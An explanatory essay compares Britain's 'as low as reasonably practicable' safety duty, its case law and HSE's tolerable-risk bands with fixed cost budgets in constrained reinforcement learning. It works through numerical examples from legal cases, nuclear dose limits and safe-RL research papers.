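# Tolerable-risk limits and the "as low as reasonably practicable" duty as models for safety budgets in learned systems

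## Two ways of limiting risk: safety law and constrained learning

British regulators use the standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) to judge whether an organisation has done enough about a risk to people's lives or health. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), but regulators apply the same test to both. The duty falls on whoever creates the risk (the "dutyholder"), such as a builder or the operator of a nuclear power station.

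Engineers who build learned systems, meaning systems whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience, often limit risk in a simpler way. They set a cost budget and train the system to do its task as well as it can while keeping the average harm it causes below that number. Both methods allow a useful activity that will sometimes hurt someone. Once the risk is under the limit, a British dutyholder must still look for reasonable improvements, whereas a learned system has already met the only safety requirement in its training.

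### A ceiling with a duty beneath it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Risks above a ceiling are unacceptable, and HSE would rule out an activity that poses them whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the lowest region are broadly acceptable, meaning they are small enough that regulators stop pressing for further reductions. Risks between the ceiling and the broadly acceptable region are tolerable. People put up with them for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, on the understanding that someone has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable, and periodically checks that this is still true.

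In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that deciding what is reasonably practicable means comparing the risk a safety measure would remove with the money, time or trouble it would take. The dutyholder has to adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure may be compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for its new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. Cases in between need judgement, and HSE concedes that there is no simple formula. Instead of doing the arithmetic, inspectors usually ask whether the dutyholder follows relevant good practice, the established controls that HSE accepts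 for that kind of hazard.

The duty still applies below the bottom boundary, in the broadly acceptable region. HSE would not usually ask for further risk reduction there, but dutyholders must still make any reasonably practicable improvement. The framework is about 25 years old and still in force. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the framework to web pages, but it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

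### Reward, cost and a budget

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it learns, which gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation.

Designers can try to make such an agent careful by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it does something dangerous, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated environments for safety research, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car does better by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If the fine is too severe, the car may learn nothing useful.

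In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find penalties that work. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They tried seven sizes of penalty for each requirement. When only the marker and forbidden-ground requirements applied, two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and also did its job well. When all three requirements applied, none of the 343 combinations did.

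The alternative is to state the outcome and let the algorithm find the penalty. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps a separate tally of harm, called cost, alongside the reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. J_C(π) is the total cost on average over the same episode, and d is the budget. Many versions also discount the future:

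J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ]

C(s_t, a_t) is the cost of taking action a_t in situation s_t at step t, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later costs. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this kind of constraint as the standard way to write safety requirements for agents that learn by exploring. They describe d as "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that people choose and that does not change during training.

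The word "cost" means harm in a CMDP but the price of a safety measure in HSE's guidance. From here on, "cost" has its CMDP meaning, and "sacrifice" means what a dutyholder gives up for safety.

Many training algorithms handle the constraint by turning it into a penalty. They train the policy on reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost. After each batch of experience, they compare the average cost with the budget d and adjust λ by a fraction of the difference. If d is 10 and the fraction is 0.1, an average cost of 14 raises λ by 0.4, while an average cost of 7 lowers it by 0.3, though never below zero. In OpenAI's example, this amounts to raising the collision fine until the car's collision rate is acceptable. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that solving for λ exactly, with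 the policy held fixed, gives zero whenever cost is below d and the maximum permitted value whenever cost is above d. The gradual updates move λ in the same direction more slowly, so for a policy that stays under its budget, the penalty for further harm gradually falls to zero.

### What someone must decide before d means anything

A numerical budget does not by itself set a safety standard. On HASARD, a set of simulated tasks that an agent sees through its own camera, Yu and colleagues follow the benchmark's protocol and use a budget of 5 in three environments and 50 in the others. Judging how dangerous the agents are would also require knowing which events count toward the budget, how much each one counts, over what period they are added up, and who they could harm.

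In Ray and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots can stray into a danger zone, knock over a vase or hit a moving object. Any step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1, whatever the robot touched. This simple scoring is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it leaves out severity, and HSE treats risk as a combination of severity and likelihood.

Putting severity back means choosing a weight for each kind of harm. Suppose a bruise counts as 1 and a death as 1,000, and the budget is an average of 10 per trip. A vehicle that bruises ten people on every trip meets the budget exactly, and so does one that never bruises anybody but kills someone every hundredth trip. Whoever chose the weights made these two vehicles equivalent, perhaps without noticing.

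Researchers know that these choices are difficult. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier team that trained agents without constraints to see what costs were typical, then set the limits. That produces a usable experiment, but it bases the limit on what the agents happen to do rather than on what people should have to bear. Roy and colleagues instead restrict costs to yes-or-no events, so that one can read the budget as a frequency, such as staying off the forbidden ground 99% of the time.

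*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) goes further by trying to do without a stated cost function or budget. It learns what is unsafe from whole runs, each labelled only as safe or unsafe. The method still requires decisions about acceptable risk in two places. Something has to label the runs, and in the experiments this was a script that knew the true costs and budget. Low and Kumar also had to choose what share of runs should be safe, and they settled on 0.9 because requiring 1 would make the policy highly conservative.

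With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same collision at the start. Such discounting makes sense for money but very little for injuries, and Ray and colleagues avoid the problem by not discounting. Averaging over runs can also hide severe harm, since an average cost of 10 can come from 99 harmless runs and one with a cost of 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a stricter rule, under which the total damage must stay within the budget in every run. An agent under that rule generally has to track how much damage it has already done, because an action that is allowed early in a run can be forbidden once the budget is used up.

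British figures for individual risk give the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular or representative person. HSE usually uses a "hypothetical person", such as a worker in good health who does exactly forty hours a week, or a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site. One reason is to stop employers from making each worker's risk look small by periodically dismissing people and hiring replacements while the job stays just as dangerous. The standard CMDP instead assigns costs to episodes without tracking who is harmed, so ten harmful episodes add up to the same total whether they hurt ten people or one person ten times.

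A conversion shows how far apart the units are. HSE's ceiling for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. According to the UK government's *NTS 2025* (2026), a factsheet from its national travel survey, people in England made 841 trips each on average in 2025. Suppose a learned system drove one average person on every one of those trips, with the same risk each time, and count each trip as an episode:

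0.0001 deaths per person per year ÷ 841 trips per person per year

≈ 0.00000012 deaths per person per trip, or about 1 in 8.4 million

The per-trip limit depends on the figure of 841 trips a year. The figure for 2024 was 922, and part of the drop came from a switch to a digital travel diary that recorded fewer short walks and car trips. Using the 2024 figure would make the limit per trip about 9% tighter. The choice of person matters far more. For someone who never uses the system but lives on a street where it makes 50,000 trips a year, each with the same small chance of killing that resident, the same yearly ceiling allows a risk of 1 in 500 million per trip. That is about sixty times stricter than the limit based on 841 trips. A yearly limit therefore can't be converted into a per-episode limit without specifying whose risk it covers.

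### A condition and a comparison

If the designers have settled all of this and everyone agrees on d, checking a policy against the budget only requires comparing its expected cost with d. The check doesn't require knowing what other policies were available or what it would have taken to do better.

The ALARP test depends on what further improvements are available and how much they cost, as well as on the level of risk. Suppose two companies run delivery robots, each with an expected safety cost of 6 against a safety budget of 10. The first could halve that figure with a £200 sensor that it has not fitted. The second already has the sensor, and its next improvement would cost millions of pounds for a barely measurable gain. Both are within budget, but under ALARP the first company would almost certainly be in breach, while the second may well have done enough. If the expensive improvement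 becomes cheap a year later, the second company may have to act, even though its robots are exactly as safe as before and still within budget.

HSE's list of "fallacies" includes the idea that ALARP means continually raising standards. A new control becomes compulsory only if the sacrifice is not grossly disproportionate, so an old plant need not always match a modern one. If a hazard turns out to be smaller than people thought, HSE will accept weaker controls. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), written with the nuclear industry and its regulators, likewise distinguishes the duty from minimising risk whatever the sacrifice. It also describes demonstrating ALARP as a continuous process. The comparison between risk and sacrifice continues, but it can favour leaving things as they are year after year.

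The two methods also set outcomes and trade-offs in opposite orders. In constrained learning, designers pick the outcomes and the algorithm works out the trade-offs, which OpenAI presents as an advantage. ALARP starts from a trade-off, the rule about gross disproportion, and the level of risk is whatever remains once the dutyholder has applied it. The multiplier λ is therefore a poor substitute for the legal test, although both give harm a weight. λ depends on the budget d, so a designer who loosens the budget generally lowers the weight on harm, while a British dutyholder cannot lower it by choosing a less demanding target.

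Ray and colleagues contend that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system "meaningfully or usefully safer", and that d should be set there. This is surely right for some costs. A robot that already keeps two metres from every wall gains nothing from keeping three. But the argument only supports a budget at roughly the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. If d is set at the upper limit of tolerable risk instead, the constraint requires no further reduction within the tolerable region, where the British duty mainly applies. Setting d at the lower boundary creates the opposite problem, because the constraint then forbids activities that the law would tolerate from an operator who had done everything reasonable.

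British law uses fixed limits too. *Ways of Working* tells the nuclear industry to be clear about which requirements set a goal, as ALARP does, and which are limits of another kind, such as those on an individual's radiation dose. A cost budget resembles a dose limit because a policy either meets it or fails it. ALARP requires a continuing comparison between each measure still available and the sacrifice it would take. The question is whether a fixed budget can express this duty to keep reducing risk below the limit and, if it cannot, what else an engineer would have to write into the training or leave to the people responsible for it.

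## The coal mine case that defined "reasonably practicable"

The test of how much a British dutyholder must do to reduce a risk comes from a lawsuit over a death in a Welsh coal mine. Joseph Edwards worked at Marine Colliery as a timberman, propping up roofs and walls. He was walking along an underground road when part of the side collapsed and killed him. The wall had looked sound, but it hid a "glassy slant", a slab of hard, slippery material that doesn't bind to the rock around it, in this case a fossilised tree. The road was only 400 yards long, and about half of it already had supports, though not the part where Edwards died.

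Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine's owner had to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed could avoid paying compensation only by proving that securing them had not been reasonably practicable. The owner was the National Coal Board, the public body that had taken over Britain's mines less than a year before the accident. Its lawyers argued that nobody could have detected the slant. They said the only real protection would be to line every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which would be an impossible burden. The opposing lawyers replied that expense was irrelevant and that the court should not hear evidence about it. The trial judge found for the Board.

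In 1949 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision, although all three judges accepted that expense could be a defence. The Board lost because it gave the court no proper evidence of what supporting this road would have taken, or of how that compared with the danger. The court therefore never found out whether the supports would have been worth the expense. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting the road was reasonably practicable, even though more than half of the existing roads had supports. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that the Board might have had a defence if it had planned to secure all the roads, most urgent first, and proved that it could not have reached this one in time, but it offered no such evidence.

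### From two scales to a number

Lord Justice Asquith set out the method that regulators still quote, weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner who leaves out a safety measure has to prove a "gross disproportion" between the two, and must make the comparison before any accident happens.

If both sides are in pounds, the rule comes down to one line:

a measure is compulsory unless sacrifice > F × expected harm prevented

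The owner may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is more than F times the benefit, where F is the disproportion factor. Suppose a measure would cost £300,000 and prevent £100,000 of expected harm. The harm could be a one-in-twenty chance of a single death over the life of a plant, with preventing a death valued at £2 million, roughly the Treasury's figure. The sacrifice is three times the benefit, so the owner may refuse the measure if F is 1. If F is 5, the owner must adopt it at any cost up to £500,000.

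Asquith did not put a number on "gross" disproportion. HSE lets the disproportion factor grow with the size of the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that in the nuclear industry the factor has in practice ranged from 1 at the edge of the broadly acceptable region to 10 at the limit of tolerable risk.

There is a decent argument for tilting the scales like this. The owner usually makes the estimates, and an owner who wants to avoid the expense has a reason to underestimate the harm. At a factor of 5, the £300,000 measure stays compulsory unless the estimate of harm drops below £60,000, so the owner can be fairly optimistic about the danger and still have to act. The owner also keeps the money saved by leaving a measure out, while someone else, here Edwards, bears the risk.

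### A crime, with the burden on the accused

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended this standard beyond mines. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires employers to protect other people whom the business may affect, such as passers-by, to the same standard. Breaching these duties is a crime, whereas Edwards was a claim for compensation.

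Section 40 also keeps the burden of proof on the employer. Once the prosecution has shown that the employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in *R v Davies* in 2002, partly because an employer is better placed than a prosecutor to know what it could have done.

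The European Commission thought the British standard too lenient and took the UK to the European Court of Justice, in case C-127/05. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work. It let countries make exceptions for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, or for exceptional events that due care could not have prevented. The Commission argued that a British employer could also avoid liability by showing that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate in money, time or trouble.

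The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It did not accept that the directive made employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. It also held that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of what the directive required, so the Commission, like the Coal Board, lost because it failed to prove its case. The Court did not go as far as endorsing the gross disproportion test.

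### Whether the sacrifice must be "grossly" disproportionate

Of the three judges in Edwards, only Asquith used the word "gross". Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight expense should carry. Lord Justice Singleton seems to have been reluctant to let expense count at all. The House of Lords had decided an earlier case, in 1938, by asking whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were "so disproportionate" to the risk that the employer could leave it out.

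The House of Lords returned to the question in *Marshall v Gotham* in 1954, after a hidden fault brought down the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a miner. This time the owner won. No such fault had appeared in that mine for 20 years, and props would have given only partial protection. Lord Oaksey asked whether the precautions were "disproportionate", omitting "grossly", while Lord Reid endorsed Asquith's approach, which included the word. The two judges apparently did not think that they disagreed.

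Fingleton, an economist who led a taskforce on nuclear regulation for the Prime Minister, calls the case law inconsistent. That is fair, but his history of it is slightly oversimplified. He presents plain disproportion as the early test and "gross" as an addition by later judges, yet the sentence he quotes for the early test is Lord Oaksey's, from five years after Edwards.

The sharpest criticism of the gross disproportion test came in *Baker v Quantum*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Textile workers had lost hearing in factories where the noise was mostly between 85 and 90 decibels, when the official code of practice set the limit at 90. They sued under the Factories Act 1961, which also used the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The employers won by three judges to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which in his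 view only required employers to show that they had done all that was reasonably practicable.

Fingleton notes that lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. HSE still instructs new staff, in a guide updated in July 2024, to apply Asquith's version. The employer's duty in the £300,000 example could depend on who is right. If "reasonably practicable" only means that the benefit should at least match the sacrifice, the employer may refuse.

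### Replacing the test or defining it

Fingleton's Recommendation 8, published in November 2025, would settle the matter by dropping gross disproportion. The government would make regulations under the 1974 Act so that the test became what is proportionate, judged by six factors:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how badly it could harm people, and how many
- the money, time and difficulty the measure would take
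- any relevant policy guidance from ministers or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, wholly or partly

The first four would have been familiar to Asquith. The fifth would let ministers influence the answer without going back to Parliament. The sixth is the biggest change, because it counts the value of the activity itself. ALARP does not explicitly include wider social benefits at present, although Fingleton notes that regulators have sometimes used "trouble" to decide whether a nuclear plant should keep running. Under the new test, an operator could argue against a safety measure on the grounds that the country needs the electricity.

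The recommendation gives no number and no rule for weighing the factors against each other. An engineer considering the £300,000 measure would know that the old presumption in favour of safety had gone, but not whether a cost of three times the benefit was now too high. That cost probably would be too high, since Fingleton wants the rules to "err on the side of proportionality".

He mainly argues that other countries do not use gross disproportion and that British nuclear projects spend heavily for very little gain in safety. His examples of waste are striking, but they don't show that requiring gross disproportion is to blame. When Hitachi-GE submitted a reactor design for British approval, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. One alternative involved a 230-metre ramp. Fingleton describes the alternatives as "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test already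 ruled them out, and the original design was eventually accepted.

The same reactor got expensive air filters that reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If this refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, Fingleton's figure for cancer risk, 0.005% per millisievert, implies that the filters lower each exposed person's chance of a fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure. Even if a million people benefited this much, which is a generous assumption, the filters would prevent one death every 200 years. At £2 million a death, that is worth £10,000 a year, so a factor of 10 would justify spending at most £100,000 a year. Fingleton attributes many such decisions to operators who find it easier to give in than to argue with the regulator. He also reports that most ALARP assessments in the industry rest on qualitative arguments, with little analysis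 of expense, so lowering the factor to 1 would not necessarily make companies start doing this calculation.

The UK government accepted all of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but on this one it chose to define the "grossly disproportionate" test rather than abolish it. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, it promised to put the definition in legislation so that nuclear employers could more easily tell what the term means in practice. It also promised to maintain the present level of protection, and a statement to the UK Parliament repeated that assurance for workers and the public. It is hard to see how a definition could both keep that level of protection and let operators refuse many measures they must adopt today, unless operators have been doing more than the law requires. The government seems to think they have, since it blames a culture of risk aversion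 for stretching ALARP too far.

The 1974 Act applies to nearly every workplace, so defining "reasonably practicable" for the nuclear industry alone would leave its meaning disputed everywhere else. If the definition applied to every workplace, nuclear policy would change safety duties across the whole economy. Nail (2025) noted in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary published on the day of Fingleton's report, that the recommendation had important implications well beyond the nuclear industry.

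Ministers planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise any changes before the end of the year, but by early December no consultation on the definition and no draft regulations could be found. The Office for Nuclear Regulation did consult from July to September on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety, with a final version due in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Those principles cannot change what the Act means. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports a think tank's finding that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September, and that some promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

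Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object to the overall direction of the reforms. In the policy brief *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down safety risks.

### What counts as one measure

With or without the word "gross", a dutyholder has to apply the test to particular measures, and the result depends a good deal on how those measures are divided. The Coal Board's lawyers treated lining every road in every mine as a single measure, which made the measure look absurd.

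Suppose a mine has 100 roads and lining each one costs £10,000. Ten of them run through bad rock, where lining would prevent £20,000 of expected harm per road, compared with £500 per road in the other 90. Lining all of them costs £1 million and prevents £245,000 of harm. The cost is about 4 times the benefit, so with F at 3 the owner may refuse. If each road is assessed separately, the owner must line the ten dangerous ones but may refuse to line the other 90. The judges in Edwards did not agree on the right unit. Singleton considered only the road where the accident happened, while Asquith was willing to consider either that road or the mines as a whole, and found the Board's evidence inadequate for both.

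The order in which an owner considers precautions can also change which ones are compulsory. Suppose a machine has £100,000 of expected harm. A guard for £80,000 or an alarm for £150,000 would each prevent £90,000 of it, and together they would prevent all of it. With F at 3, either one is compulsory if considered first. Once the guard is in place, the alarm would prevent only the last £10,000, at a cost fifteen times the benefit, so the owner may refuse it. HSE makes a similar point when it warns inspectors against demanding barrier after barrier, because each extra one must pass the test itself. But an owner who considered the alarm first would fit it, refuse the guard, and spend £70,000 more for the same safety.

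Comparing whole combinations avoids this problem. For each available combination x, add the sacrifice S(x) to F times the harm that would remain, H(x), and choose the combination with the lowest total:

minimise S(x) + F × H(x)

The guard alone scores £80,000 + 3 × £10,000 = £110,000. The alarm alone scores £180,000, both together £230,000 and neither £300,000, so the guard alone is the best option. No court has laid down this formula, and it leaves out everything that is hard to price, but it shows how the test differs from a budget. An engineer could train a learned system on a similar sum, with F as a fixed penalty on harm, and the penalty would not fade away once harm fell below some number d.

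The minimum depends on the list of combinations, however, and the list goes out of date. Suppose the £300,000 measure from earlier would prevent its £100,000 of harm evenly over ten years, and F is 2. The owner may refuse the measure. If the price falls to £90,000 after a year, with £90,000 of harm still to prevent, the measure becomes compulsory. If the price doesn't fall to £90,000 until the plant has two years left to run, the measure can prevent only £20,000 of harm and the owner may still refuse it.

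The duty covers measures that a dutyholder never considered. An inspector or prosecutor can point to such a measure, and in court the company would then have to prove that the measure was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board's officials had never asked what was reasonably practicable for the road where Edwards died, so they had no assessment of the risk or of the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

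## Sizewell B and the three bands of risk

The gross disproportion test sets no upper limit on risk. If every remaining precaution would cost far too much for the risk it removes, the employer has met the duty, however dangerous the work still is. When a risk is already tiny, somebody can nearly always think of one more cheap precaution, and inspectors cannot pursue them all. HSE's three bands, which grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, address both problems.

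### From one power station to every workplace

Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, ran the inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor that the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. He thought that public opinion should underlie such judgements, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which described this attitude as new. Until then, experts had mostly kept the subject to themselves, and some said openly that ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk.

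HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one, which people would take more or less as it was. HSE invited comments from the public, but few came. In July 1988 the energy secretary told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had responded (Hansard, 1988).

The next inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, examined the figures more closely. Michael Barnes, the barrister in charge, broadly accepted HSE's account but wanted a stricter limit on the risk to any member of the public, 1 in 100,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. In its 1992 revision, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk that any large plant in any industry should impose. It adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because their designers could now broadly achieve it.

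Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a station's workers. HSE thought this might help managers but would not work as a standard, because including temporary staff, or people who never work with radiation, would change the average without making anybody safer.

By 1992 HSE was already using the approach for other major industrial hazards. In 2001 *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended it to everything the 1974 Act covers. HSE had received more than 150 responses to the draft and reported that nobody had identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties.

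### Where the three figures came from

The ceiling for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. HSE based it on existing risks at work, since this was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted around 1990. Miners at the coalface, roofers and offshore oil workers faced roughly this risk, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. Over a forty-year career, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about a 4% chance of being killed at work.

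People expect much lower risks from other people's activities than from their own. HSE therefore set the ceiling for members of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year. In 1992 this was about the average person's annual chance of dying in a traffic accident.

The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, for workers and the public alike. HSE compared this with the risk of dying at home from electrocution, or from a gas fire or explosion. It was about ten times the risk of being killed by lightning. To illustrate the number, HSE noted that a pound of sugar contains about a million grains.

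In 2001 HSE added two arguments for the lower boundary. One was that people already face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so another 1 in a million hardly matters. The other was that many activities with risks this small, such as supplying electricity, prevent far more deaths than they cause.

The comparison with background risk works well for 1 in a million but much less well for the public ceiling of 1 in 10,000. In HSE's tables, a girl aged 5 to 14 had a 1 in 8,696 chance of dying from any cause in 1999. Adding a risk at the ceiling would nearly double her chance of dying, but would barely change that of a man in his late sixties. HSE's nuclear assessments include a child who never leaves the nearest house, so the ceiling has to cover this case.

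Everyday comparisons also go out of date. By 1999 the risk of dying on the roads had fallen to 1 in 16,800, but HSE left the public ceiling unchanged. This probably made little practical difference, because HSE said the upper limits "rarely bite". It had derived them from the activities hardest to control, and most industries did much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Some jobs within each industry were more dangerous than these averages, but all three rates were less than a tenth of the ceiling for workers.

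HSE described all of its figures as guidelines to be used with common sense and "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". For instance, rescue crews may exceed the ceiling for a short time to save lives. HSE also has a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once.

An average risk below the bottom boundary doesn't always rule out enforcement either. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain through fires, explosions and carbon monoxide. HSE still took enforcement action, because unscrupulous landlords were skipping safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk. HSE presented this as a case of public concern overriding the numbers. The ordinary legal test would also have supported enforcement, since the checks were cheap and the national average was a very poor guide to the risk those tenants faced.

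### The bands and the legal duty

The bands are regulators' policy, while the duty to do what is reasonably practicable is law. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear inspection from HSE, distinguishes the two in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (last updated in October 2025). An operator that has done everything reasonably practicable has met the duty, but its risk may still be unacceptable, in which case it will get the closest attention from inspectors. An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable is breaking the law if it hasn't made a cheap improvement that is available, but inspectors will probably leave it alone.

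Many people nevertheless believe that the duty stops at 1 in a million, and HSE is partly responsible. In 1992 HSE wrote that below this level it would not be reasonable to consider improving standards "if these involved a cost". HSE corrected this in its 2001 text, stating that dutyholders must still make any reasonably practicable improvement.

The correction matters because the amount worth spending on safety depends on how many people are exposed. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, then removing a risk of 1 in a million a year is worth £2 a year for each person exposed. For a plant with 500 neighbours, that comes to £1,000 a year, which pays for little safety engineering. For a product with ten million users at the same individual risk, it comes to £20 million a year, and about ten users would die each year without any improvement. Both cases fall on the same boundary for individual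 risk, but the product's maker could still have many safety improvements to make.

A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if it has been reduced as low as reasonably practicable. Being in the band doesn't prove that it has been, though the name "tolerable" encourages that assumption. A company that leaves out a cheap and effective safeguard, like the £200 sensor on the delivery robots, is in breach wherever in the band its risk lies. HSE made the same point in 1988 about toxic and cancer-causing materials, for which employers had to keep exposure below a fixed limit and then reduce it further if they reasonably could.

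### From yearly risk to radiation dose

Nuclear regulators express the bands as radiation doses and equipment failure rates, because engineers can measure or estimate these but can't directly measure a yearly chance of death. ONR's safety assessment principles, which inspectors use to judge an operator's safety case, contain nine numerical targets. Each has a Basic Safety Level, which marks the top of the tolerable region, and a Basic Safety Objective, which marks the bottom.

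For a member of the public, the Objective for normal operation is a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. It follows from the 1 in a million boundary and HSE's 1992 estimate that each millisievert carries a 5 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer, which is 5% per sievert:

0.000001 deaths per year ÷ 0.05 deaths per sievert

= 0.00002 sieverts per year, or 0.02 millisieverts per year

This is a very small dose. A passenger on a jet receives about as much in five hours, and a chest X-ray gives more than twice as much. People in Britain get an average of about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources. In parts of Cornwall, radon gas seeping into houses gives residents 10 to 20 millisieverts a year, at least 500 times the Objective.

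The same conversion turns the ceiling for workers into 20 millisieverts a year, the dose limit regulators were adopting in 1992. The general ceiling for the public becomes 2 millisieverts a year, twice the present legal limit of 1 millisievert for radiation.

The figure of 0.02 is an estimate that depends on two assumptions. There is little or no direct evidence of harm at such low doses, so scientists estimate the risk from data on people who received much higher doses, including atomic bomb survivors and radiotherapy patients. They assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, and that it does so all the way down to zero.

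The calculation also treats a cancer death decades later as equal to an immediate death in an accident. HSE estimated that a typical radiation death takes 15 years of life and a typical accidental death 35, and acknowledged that ignoring the difference exaggerates the importance of radiation. Weighting deaths by the years lost would raise the Objective to about 0.047 millisieverts. There is now a dispute over whether operators should have to spend money to get below 0.02 millisieverts. An engineer choosing a safety budget for a learned system would need a similar conversion between something the system can record, such as hard braking, and the injuries people care about.

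For accidents, ONR limits how often each size of dose may occur. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, gives these maximum frequencies for accidents at one facility that could expose someone outside the site:

| Dose (millisieverts) | Top of the tolerable region | Bottom of the tolerable region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | once a year | once in 100 years |
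| 1 to 10 | once in 10 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 10 to 100 | once in 100 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| over 1,000 | once in 10,000 years | once in 1 million years |

Up to 1,000 millisieverts, an accident that gives ten times the dose has to be ten times rarer. A single budget for the average yearly dose would weigh accidents in the same way, but it would let an operator offset too many large accidents with fewer small ones. ONR prevents this by comparing each row with its own limit. The equivalent for a learned system would be five separate budgets, one for each level of severity.

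ONR is also wary of averaging risk over time. Suppose a plant is at ten times the public ceiling for three days of repairs and at 1 in a million for the rest of the year. Its risk for the whole year is about 1 in 110,000, well within the tolerable region. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies only on this kind of averaging, or only on the short duration. The operator has to assess the risk during the repairs and show that it has suitable controls for that period. By contrast, the constraint in a standard CMDP limits only the expected total, so a policy may concentrate its danger in a few moments if the rest of the episode is safe enough.

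Basic Safety Levels mark the top of the tolerable region, but they are not absolute limits. An old plant may exceed one because it was built to earlier standards or has deteriorated. Under the draft principles, it may keep running if the operator can show that no further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce it as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down.

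### A price on harm that falls with the risk

The bands also affect how much an operator has to spend, because the disproportion factor rises with the risk. On Fingleton's figures, the factor is about 1 at the Basic Safety Objective and 10 at the Basic Safety Level. HSE noted in 1992 that the courts had never set precise values for it, and that neither regulators nor industry wanted them to.

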